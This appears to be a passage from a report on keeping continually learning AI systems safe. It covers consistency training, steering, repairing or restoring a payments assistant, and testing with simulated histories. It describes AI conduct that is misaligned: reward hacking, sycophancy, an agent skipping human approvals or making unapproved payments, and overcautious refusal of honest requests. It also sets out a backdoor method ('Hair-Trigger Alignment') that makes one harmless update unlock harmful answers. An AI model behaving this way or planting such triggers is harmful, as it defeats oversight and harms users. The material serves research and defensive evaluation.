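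A change in what training favours can also fix one fault and worsen another. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) of AISI studied methods that train a model to behave consistently, for example across several attempts at a question or several wordings of it. Developers like these methods because they need few or no human-written answers. Africa and Mani gave each of 108 open models one of four faults, then applied seven such methods in 602 runs. The most powerful method trained a model to produce the same activations whether or not a prompt contained a cue that tends to bring out the fault.

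| Fault | Runs in which it became rarer | Average change with the most powerful method |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.2 points |
| Reward hacking | 63% | −55.2 points |
| Relying on misleading clues | 50% | +9.5 points |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 points |

Training a model on the answers it gives most often can entrench a fault. Suppose a model flatters the user 70% of the time, and the developer trains it on whichever kind of answer it gives in at least two of three attempts. That answer is flattery with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or about 78%, so flattery is more common in the training examples than in the model's original answers. If the model had flattered only 20% of the time, about 10% of the training examples would have been flattering. The sycophantic models gave much the same flattering answer each time, while the reward-hacking models used many different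 tricks.

Selection was only part of the explanation. Training a model on a single, unselected answer of its own to each question also reduced reward hacking, by 7 points on average, and left sycophancy almost unchanged. Training on answers that a separate reward model preferred reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment but increased sycophancy, so repairing a model by changing its rewards may reduce some harmful dispositions while strengthening others.

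Sycophancy increased a lot in Llama models without instruction training and barely changed in those with it, so a commercial assistant may be less at risk. But the models also became slightly more willing to help with harmful requests in 489 of 494 runs. A company that uses such a method should test for every fault it cares about, including those the assistant didn't have before.

### Steering

Researchers can also counteract a fault without retraining by changing the model's activations while it runs. This is more like medication than altering rewards is, because the effect lasts only while the operator keeps applying the change. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) steered a single internal feature to bring misaligned models back to nearly their normal rates of misbehaviour.

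The timing of steering matters, because steering a model away from a bad persona during training can increase misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes an experiment in which researchers did this while a model trained on harmful medical advice, and misalignment rose from about 24% to about 51%. The arithmetic of preventative steering may explain why. If fitting the examples requires a malice level of 5 and steering subtracts 5, the weights have to learn to supply 10, and all 10 remain when the steering stops. The result comes from one training run per condition on a small model, and it did not hold for other methods of removing the persona.

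### Recovery without outside help

An assistant that gives an unsafe reply sometimes corrects itself later in the conversation. *Learning from Mistakes* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026) looked for such corrections in 597 conversations in which master's students tried to make a 7-billion-parameter model misbehave. An automatic safety checker found unsafe replies in 202 conversations (33.8%). In 87 of these (14.6% of the total), the model later gave a safe reply. The recovery lasted between three and four exchanges on average.

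This is weak evidence of self-correction. The researchers counted any safe reply after an unsafe one as a recovery, even if the student had asked for something harmless. The checker agreed with human judgments of whole conversations only 77% of the time, and a larger version of it found fewer and shorter recoveries. The model's weights never changed, so the study is about recovery within a conversation, not recovery from a learned disposition.

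Developers can train models to recover from their mistakes. *Self-ReSET* (2026) cites earlier work in which imitating written examples of recovery helped reasoning models less than reinforcement learning did, because the examples differed from the models' own mistakes. If that holds more widely, a company should base recovery training on its own assistant's mistakes.

Excessive suspicion may be especially unlikely to correct itself, because an assistant that refuses every backup request never finds out that the requests were honest. Howard (2025), in *The Irrational Machine*, found a similar pattern in simulated robots, which kept taking long detours around places they had learned to avoid even when they could see a safe route. A repair would have to make the assistant carry out honest requests in a simulation that also includes some attacks, so that it keeps the caution it needs.

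### Deleting, correcting or retraining

When a saved note causes the fault, deleting it is usually the most effective repair. In the malware tests of Shao and colleagues, telling the agent to treat its saved strategies only as references restored little more than a quarter of its lost refusals. Removing the strategies would have restored all the refusals, but the agent would also have lost the useful strategies. Shao and colleagues also added a safety instruction to the step that combined several answers into one, which again restored only part of the loss. Refusals rose from 5.6% to 13.1%, but had been 36.3% before that step was introduced.

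Deletion can still backfire in the way Behzadan and colleagues feared. Suppose the assistant recorded in one note that skipping approval saved time on the test database, and in another that skipping it on the live database caused an outage. If someone deletes the second note because it records a harmful experience, only the encouraging one remains. The company should instead delete the encouraging note, or reword it to apply only to the test database and have the software enforce that limit.

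If the fault is in the model's weights, the company can't fix it by deleting a note. It can remove an add-on if the fault is there, or retrain the model. The effects of training a model to unlearn something are hard to confine. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes models that refused less in unrelated subjects after researchers trained them to stop refusing requests in one subject. Adding a small set of examples from the affected subjects to the training largely restored those refusals. This supports the 2018 warning only in part, because the researchers were removing safe behaviour, not a harmful experience.

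Even ordinary retraining can make a model less safe. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compared successive versions of the open model OLMo 3 and found that direct preference optimization (DPO) raised the rate of unsafe answers in both of the model's main branches. The company should keep every intermediate version of a repair and choose the one that tests best, which may not be the last.

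### Restore, repair or retire

Repair keeps the recent learning but risks leaving a hidden fault. With the invented figures used earlier, restoring a fully taught assistant loses about $100,000 of learning, and a harmful disposition costs $400,000 a day. If a repair that passes its tests still has the fault with probability *q*, and the company then takes *D* days to notice, repair is the cheaper choice when

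*q* × *D* × 400,000 < 100,000, or *q* × *D* < 0.25.

This ignores the cost of the repair and assumes that the restored version is sound.

Suppose half of all repairs fail, and every successful one passes the tests. If the tests catch 90% of the failures, *q* is 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. Repair is then worthwhile if the company would notice a remaining fault within two days. If the tests catch only half of the failures, *q* is 33%, and the company should restore. Conditional misalignment makes repair less attractive, because a fault that got past the tests will probably get past the daily probes too. If the company would take ten days to notice the fault, restoring is better even when the tests catch 90% of failures.

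Retiring a system means taking it out of service for good and doing the work another way, perhaps with an assistant that doesn't learn. The table shows how the same reasoning applies to common cases.

| Severity | Cause | Value of recent learning | Tests | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor, such as needless refusals | A known note | Any | Reproduce the fault reliably | Repair by deleting or correcting the note |
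| Minor | Known, in the weights | High | Good, and include prompts like the original experience | Repair by retraining |
| Minor | Known, in the weights | Low | Any | Restore |
| Minor | Unknown | Any | Any | Restore, and study the faulty copy |
| Serious, such as unapproved payments | Known | High | Good | Restore, then add back screened lessons |
| Serious | Known | Low | Good | Restore |
| Serious | Unknown, or known but hard to test | Any | Poor | Return to the original tested version, with learning off |
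| Serious, and no snapshot passes or the fault keeps returning | Any | Any | Any | Retire |
| Possibly catastrophic | Any | Any | Cannot rule the fault out | Retire from that task |

The company can put a restored version into service so the engineers can get back to work while it retrains a copy of the faulty version in isolation, where failed attempts do no harm. If the repaired copy passes the same tests as the restored version, including those built from the original fault, the company can consider switching to it.

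## Testing whether the safeguards work

The repaired assistant passes every test on Friday and starts learning again on Monday. By Tuesday, it is slightly different from the system the company tested. The company could test again at the end of the quarter, but it could miss a problem that appears and disappears between tests.

*DoppelVet* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) followed 464 small programs through ten rounds of self-updating. The programs moved an agent around simple grid worlds with a visible task score and a hidden safety score. With the ordinary rule for accepting updates and no rollback, safety got worse at some point in 30.4% of the histories, but it was still worse at the end in only 7.8%. Testing only at the start and the end would have missed about three quarters of the affected histories. In one experiment by Zhang and colleagues, every program that Claude Sonnet 4.5 edited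 was correct at the start and at the end, yet some acted without permission in between. If the payments assistant did that, it would already have sent the money by the end.

Averages can hide damage too. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that learned to trade in simulated markets. With one learning method, agents got worse at an earlier skill in 20.8% of histories, compared with 23.6% for agents that stored nothing. But in the worst tenth of histories, the average loss was 12.7 on the benchmark's scale, compared with 7.5 without learning.

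A test soon after an update can also miss a harmful influence. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* points out that such an influence can lie dormant across sessions before taking effect.

### Simulated histories and forecasts

Ideally, evaluators would test a system after every learning step. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider this infeasible for a general-purpose system that learns separately from each user. They propose running many simulated histories before release to map what the system can become, then forecasting how each deployed copy will develop.

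The simulated histories take place in a sandbox, where many copies of the system work and learn in parallel. Evaluators can script the events, use simulated users who react to the system, or let the system choose what to do next. Feedback can come from fixed rules, simulated people or the system's own reflection. At regular intervals, the evaluators switch learning off, test each copy's abilities and dispositions, and then let it continue.

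The payments company might run 200 copies of the AI through a simulated quarter, half with patient engineers and half with impatient ones. If 3% of the first group and 20% of the second skip approvals, the company knows to watch teams with impatient engineers more closely.

The same histories can be used to train a forecasting program. For example, it can learn to predict a copy's test results on day 20 from the copy's state on day 10 and its experiences on days 11 to 20. The forecasts should be calibrated, so that when the program gives a 20% chance of trouble, trouble follows about 20% of the time. The program should also report when a copy is becoming hard to predict. Pacchiardi and colleagues think mapping matters most for drift through ordinary use, and forecasting matters most for attacks, since an attacker deliberately chooses unusual experiences.

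Some evidence suggests that forecasting a model's behavior can work. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) describes a forecaster trained to read one piece of a reasoning model's written work and predict whether that model would give the same answer again, and how it would respond to a changed input. The forecaster did better than simpler methods. But the reasoning model was fixed, so the result doesn't show that anyone can forecast how dispositions will change through learning.

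### Why the histories could mislead

Pacchiardi and colleagues concede two obstacles known from the mathematics of changing systems. The first is chaos, in which tiny differences grow until prediction fails, as in weather forecasting. If two copies of an AI differ slightly and each update multiplies the difference by 1.1, the difference will be about 117 times as large after 50 updates. Measuring the starting state twice as precisely would extend a forecast by only about seven updates.

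The second obstacle is that a system may have several stable end states, called attractors. Suppose the assistant skips approval in a share *s* of cases, and its habits and the engineers' expectations reinforce each other, so that the next month's share is

*s*′ = 3*s*² − 2*s*³

A copy that starts at 10% falls to about 3% and then towards zero, but one that an unusual month has pushed to 55% rises to about 57% and eventually approaches 100%. If every simulated copy starts near 10%, the evaluators will never see the bad outcome, however many copies they run.

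One pair of diverging histories can prove that a system is chaotic, and one bad history can reveal another attractor, but no number of good histories can rule out either. If 1% of ordinary histories end badly, evaluators need to test about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing one that does. Even then, they learn little about histories that an attacker would construct.

Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest designing systems that are easier to evaluate. A developer could stop a system from accumulating experience beyond the period over which forecasts are reliable, or pause learning when predictions start to fail. Another option is a contractive update rule, which shrinks differences between copies of the system. If each update multiplies a difference by 0.9, about 0.5% of it remains after 50 updates. But a useful lesson that only one copy has learned would fade at the same rate.

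They also consider the view that no general-purpose learning system can avoid both obstacles. They accept that this may be true but say only experiments can settle it, which is reasonable but leaves the usefulness of their proposal uncertain. They reject the view that filtering a system's outputs is enough, because filters may miss newly learned behaviour or catch it too late. They argue that developers' existing adversarial testing and fine-tuning explore possible behaviour but ignore the experiences a particular copy will have. They see the possibility that users can already build untested agents from a released model as a further reason to study how those agents change.

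### "Hair-Trigger Alignment"

Testers have to let a system learn in order to map its histories. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz et al., 2026) proves that, for systems that learn through weights, testing the released model from outside is not a substitute, because two models can give identical answers to every possible question and still behave differently after the same harmless update.

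A model with two weights shows how. It multiplies its input *x* by both weights, so its output is *abx*. One version has *a* = 1 and *b* = 1, and the other has *a* = 10 and *b* = 0.1. Both always output *x*, so no question can tell them apart. Now train each for one step on a harmless example in which an input of 1 should give 1.1. The error is 0.1, and training moves each weight in proportion to the error and to the other weight. With a step size of 0.1:

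| | Weights before | Output for 1, before | Weights after | Output for 1, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1.01 and 1.01 | 1.02 |
| Second version | 10 and 0.1 | 1 | 10.001 and 0.2 | 2.00 |

The proof does this with whole layers. If a network multiplies its input by *W*₁ and then by *W*₂, a developer can insert an invertible grid of numbers *A* and its inverse without changing any output:

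(*W*₂*A*⁻¹)(*AW*₁) = *W*₂*W*₁

The choice of *A* changes how the network learns. Bakman and colleagues show that someone can choose *A* so that one training step on harmless data makes the model give a particular forbidden answer to a particular question. The data can be about an unrelated topic, but its internal representation must overlap a little with that of the forbidden question. They also prove that the number of forbidden answers someone can hide in a model this way can grow in proportion to the number of its hidden weights.

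To test the idea on language models, they trained two small ones to be fragile, using

loss = *L*(*θ*; safe answers) + *L*(*θ* − *η*∇*L*(*θ*; harmless data); harmful answers)

Here *θ* is the model's weights and *L* is the error on a set of examples. The first term rewards safe behaviour now. The second applies one imaginary training step of size *η* on harmless data and rewards harmful behaviour afterwards. The harmless data was 32 general instructions from a collection called Alpaca. These are the results for Llama-3.2-3B:

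| Model and update | Harmful requests handled safely | Trivia answered correctly | Private facts revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, before | 97.5% | 58.8% | 0% |
| Ordinary, after the Alpaca update | 97.3% | 58.2% | 0% |
| Fragile, before | 95.4% | 54.9% | 0% |
| Fragile, after the same update | 8.5% | 6.2% | 100% |
| Fragile, after different Alpaca examples | 9.4% | 8.1% | 100% |
| Fragile, after instructions from another collection | 22.3% | 52.6% | 100% |
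| Fragile, after maths problems | 92.3% | 54.9% | 0% |

The trivia score measures honesty, because the researchers had trained the model to start giving false answers after the update. The second model, Mistral-7B, behaved similarly, and its rate of handling the same harmful requests safely fell from 94.8% to 4.4%. The method did not work with a step size a tenth as large.

These results don't show that ordinary models are fragile in this way. The ordinary versions barely changed after one step, and Bakman and colleagues say it is an open question whether such fragility arises without someone training for it. *SafeTune* (2026) describes earlier work in which ordinary models lost some safety over longer, harmless fine-tuning, but that is a different and slower process. Unlike the models in the proof, the fragile language models also did not behave exactly like safe ones, so a thorough enough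 test might have exposed them. Bakman and colleagues reply that an attacker could add any known test to the training.

The most likely danger for the payments company is a downloaded model that someone has sabotaged. The company can apply each planned update to a copy of the model and test the copy before release. The theorem doesn't rule out this kind of test. The trial update should use feedback from the company's own engineers, since one using maths problems would have revealed almost nothing wrong. Passing the test clears only that update, because the updated model could itself be fragile.

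Updates to notes and programs have a related weakness that is easier to deal with. In one of Duan and colleagues' grid worlds, an agent had to reach its goal without disturbing sushi on a conveyor belt. Four programs earned the same reward in the same number of steps, but two had a perfect safety score and two scored zero. A rule based only on reward and steps can't separate the safe programs from the unsafe ones at any threshold, but someone watching the agent move can. The researchers' system therefore looks for a second update with the same score but different behaviour, runs both from the same starting point, and has a language model compare their safety.

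The safeguard reduced the share of histories in which safety got worse from 30.4% to 0.4%, and kept 89.6% of the safe updates. The gain was much smaller when the updates were written memories for customer-service agents. With the safeguard, these agents broke the rules in 34 of 176 new conversations, compared with 40 under the ordinary rule, a difference that could be due to chance.

### A five-way comparison

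A reader with an agent and enough computing time could test the main safeguards against one another. The experiment starts with identical copies of one snapshot and gives them the same 60 days of simulated work under five arrangements:

| Group | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| Learning off | Nothing carries over between sessions |
| Unrestricted learning | The agent stores or trains on whatever it likes |
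| Constrained updates | Screening blocks some notes, or a penalty limits changes to the weights |
| Scheduled resets | Unrestricted learning, with a return to the tested snapshot every 15 days |
| Restoration on alarm | Unrestricted learning, with daily probes and a return to a snapshot that passes current tests |

The copies will soon diverge, because simulated engineers react to what each copy does. The experimenter should keep the tasks, the engineers' temperaments and the random settings the same for every copy, and run some histories from a script in which nobody reacts. The experimenter should also choose the reset interval, the alarm threshold and the strength of the constraints on practice histories, and not change them afterwards. Otherwise the group that gets the most tuning will probably do best.

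| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Useful learning | Success on unseen tasks, minus the success of the copy with learning off |
| Harmful actions | Number per 1,000 requests over the whole history |
| Unwarranted suspicion | Share of legitimate requests refused, minus the same share with learning off |
| Detection delay | Days from the first failure on hidden tests to the alarm |
| Learning lost | Shortfall in useful learning after each restoration, added up until the agent recovers it |
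| Relapse | Share of restored copies that show the same fault again within 30 days |

Detection delay needs the most care. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) warns that a drifting agent may look normal for a while before failing again, so one passed test shouldn't reset the measured delay. The average delay also has to include undetected faults. If the alarm catches eight faults in two days each and misses two for the remaining 40 days, the average is at least 9.6 days, compared with two days if the missed faults are left out.

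The experimenter should also record how often the agent finishes a task safely, as *SafeCoEvo* (2026) does. An agent that completes 90% of its tasks and does something unsafe in 10% could finish anywhere from 80% to 90% of them safely. The figure is 80% if the unsafe acts all occur in completed tasks and 90% if they all occur in failed ones.

Safety scores can be misleading. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuned models sometimes answer safety questions incoherently, and that automatic judges are unreliable on such answers. Conclusions about safety also depended on the choice of test and judge. The experimenter should use several tests and judges, and check that a copy that has stopped writing malware can still write ordinary code.

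### Repeated histories, hidden triggers and attackers

Testing one copy per group would prove very little, even with a thousand questions, because a single odd conversation early in its history can change everything that follows. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) similarly recommends repeating the training as well as the tests.

If 30% of unrestricted histories go wrong and constraints reduce this to 10%, the experimenter needs about 60 histories per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or about 300 for five groups. Detecting a fall from 3% to 1% would take about 760 per group. Even if none of 60 histories goes wrong, the true rate could be nearly 5%.

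The tests should be split into separate sets. Zhang and colleagues used public tests to guide learning and approve new versions, another set to choose what to restore, and hidden tests to measure the outcome. Some hidden tests should involve situations the agent has never encountered. *SafeCoEvo* reserves four whole scenarios for this.

A separate team should plant faults that appear only under certain conditions, such as on the last day of a quarter or with one supplier. The people running the safeguards shouldn't know which histories contain them. Such faults matter because misbehaviour can survive a repair and return only in settings that resemble the original training. If few faults arise naturally, planting some on known dates also provides enough cases to measure how long detection takes and how often faults return after repair.

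The experiment should run attacks in separate histories so that they don't distort the figures for ordinary use. A realistic attacker knows how the safeguards work, sees whether each attempt succeeded and can try again. In Hossain and colleagues' tests of memory screening, an attacker who could study the classifier succeeded about twice as often. If the company resets the AI every 15 days, an attacker can plant a fault just after a reset so that it lasts the full 15 days. If the company restores an earlier version whenever an alarm goes off, an attacker could trigger false alarms so that the company keeps throwing away good learning, and the experiment should count that loss as damage too.

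### What researchers have already tested

The closest published comparison is in image recognition. In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) gave image models long streams of photographs with gradually changing distortions. The models trained on their own guesses as they went. The table gives the percentage of photographs they identified correctly.

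| Method | Easy stream | Medium stream | Hard stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 33.9 | 16.9 | 1.3 |
| Unrestricted learning | 43.2 | 19.0 | 0.3 |
| Constrained updates | 49.5 | 39.2 | 0.8 |
| Scheduled full resets | 49.5 | 39.4 | 9.8 |
| Partial resets on alarm | 51.2 | 41.9 | 17.1 |

Unrestricted learning did better than no learning on the easy stream but worse on the hard one, where the model came to put nearly every picture into a few categories. Constraints worked well until conditions became severe. Testing only the easy stream would have given an experimenter little reason to prefer resets.

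The last method performed best on all three streams. It waited for an alarm before resetting, reset only the layers nearest the output, and tried to recover important lessons. In a further test with a different base method, the full system scored 21.4% on the hard stream. Replacing the alarm with a fixed schedule lowered this to 17.2%, and resetting every layer lowered it to 16.0%, so how much was reset mattered about as much as when.

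Lim and colleagues also found that a more sensitive alarm could improve accuracy, even with more false alarms, because it interrupted biased learning early. This benefit may not carry over to the payments assistant, because a full restoration could erase weeks of lessons. The experiment measured accuracy and doesn't directly address harmful dispositions.

Other studies meet different parts of the standard:

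| Study | What it includes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | Hundreds of histories, hidden safety scores and several rules for accepting updates | A comparison of resets and restoration; the long histories come only from grid worlds |
| Lin and colleagues | 1,800 task sequences, tests with learning paused, and a copy that never learns | Harmful actions, since the study measures trading skill |
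| Zhang and colleagues | Matched histories, hidden tests, and a comparison of keeping, restoring and pausing | Dispositions of a language model, since the study tests small permission programs |
| *SafeCoEvo* | Unseen scenarios and a joint measure of safety and usefulness | A comparison with resets or restoration |

Lin and colleagues also show why comparisons of safeguards should include how much useful learning they prevent. Adding safeguards to the acceptance rule cut the share of updates that made performance worse from 12.4% to 6.2%, but the share of cases in which the agent missed an available improvement rose from zero to 16.5%. The safeguards worked mainly by making the rule accept fewer updates, and did not make it better at predicting which ones would help on new tasks.

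None of these four studies measured unwarranted suspicion of users. Zhang and colleagues came closest, because programs that blocked permitted work failed their test of full correctness.

### How long a test result stays valid

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares how a test result ages to a half-life. If each day of learning has a 1% chance of making the result wrong, the chance that it still holds after *t* days is 0.99^*t*. That chance drops below 95% on the sixth day and reaches one half after 69 days. A company that needs to be 95% sure should therefore retest long before the half-life.

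Simulated histories can supply the daily figure. If three of 60 copies have broken a safety limit by day 20, the best estimate is that 5% of deployed copies will do so by then, though the true share could be as high as about 12%. Counting experience is better than counting days, since a busy team may teach its assistant as much in a week as a quiet one does in two months.

A test result can also become outdated even if the assistant hasn't changed. This happened with Zhang and colleagues' programs when the permission rules changed. The researchers suggest recording which rules applied during each test and retesting when a relevant one changes.

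The Oxford Martin piece proposes an automatic retest whenever a system drifts too far from its tested state. It also suggests that evaluators state how long their results are valid and that developers log what a system learns, but acknowledges that none of these ideas is fully developed. One difficulty is deciding how much drift should trigger a retest. A limit on how far the weights move would not have triggered one for the fragile models, whose behaviour changed completely after one small step. A limit on behaviour detects a change only after it has happened, so the company should still test each weight update before release.

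A retest also takes time, so it has to start before the assistant reaches the limit:

trigger = limit − (drift per day × days needed to retest) − measurement error

Suppose the company can accept a rise of one percentage point in unsafe actions, drift could add 0.1 points a day, a retest takes three days, and the measurement could be wrong by 0.3 points. The company should then start the retest when the measured rise reaches 0.4 points, which leaves 0.3 points for drift during the retest and 0.3 for measurement error. If the error were three points, the typical difference Kaplan found between repeated runs, the trigger would be below zero, and the company would have to use many more probes or accept a looser limit. It should also retest whenever it changes the model, tools, permissions or approval rules, even if it measures no drift.
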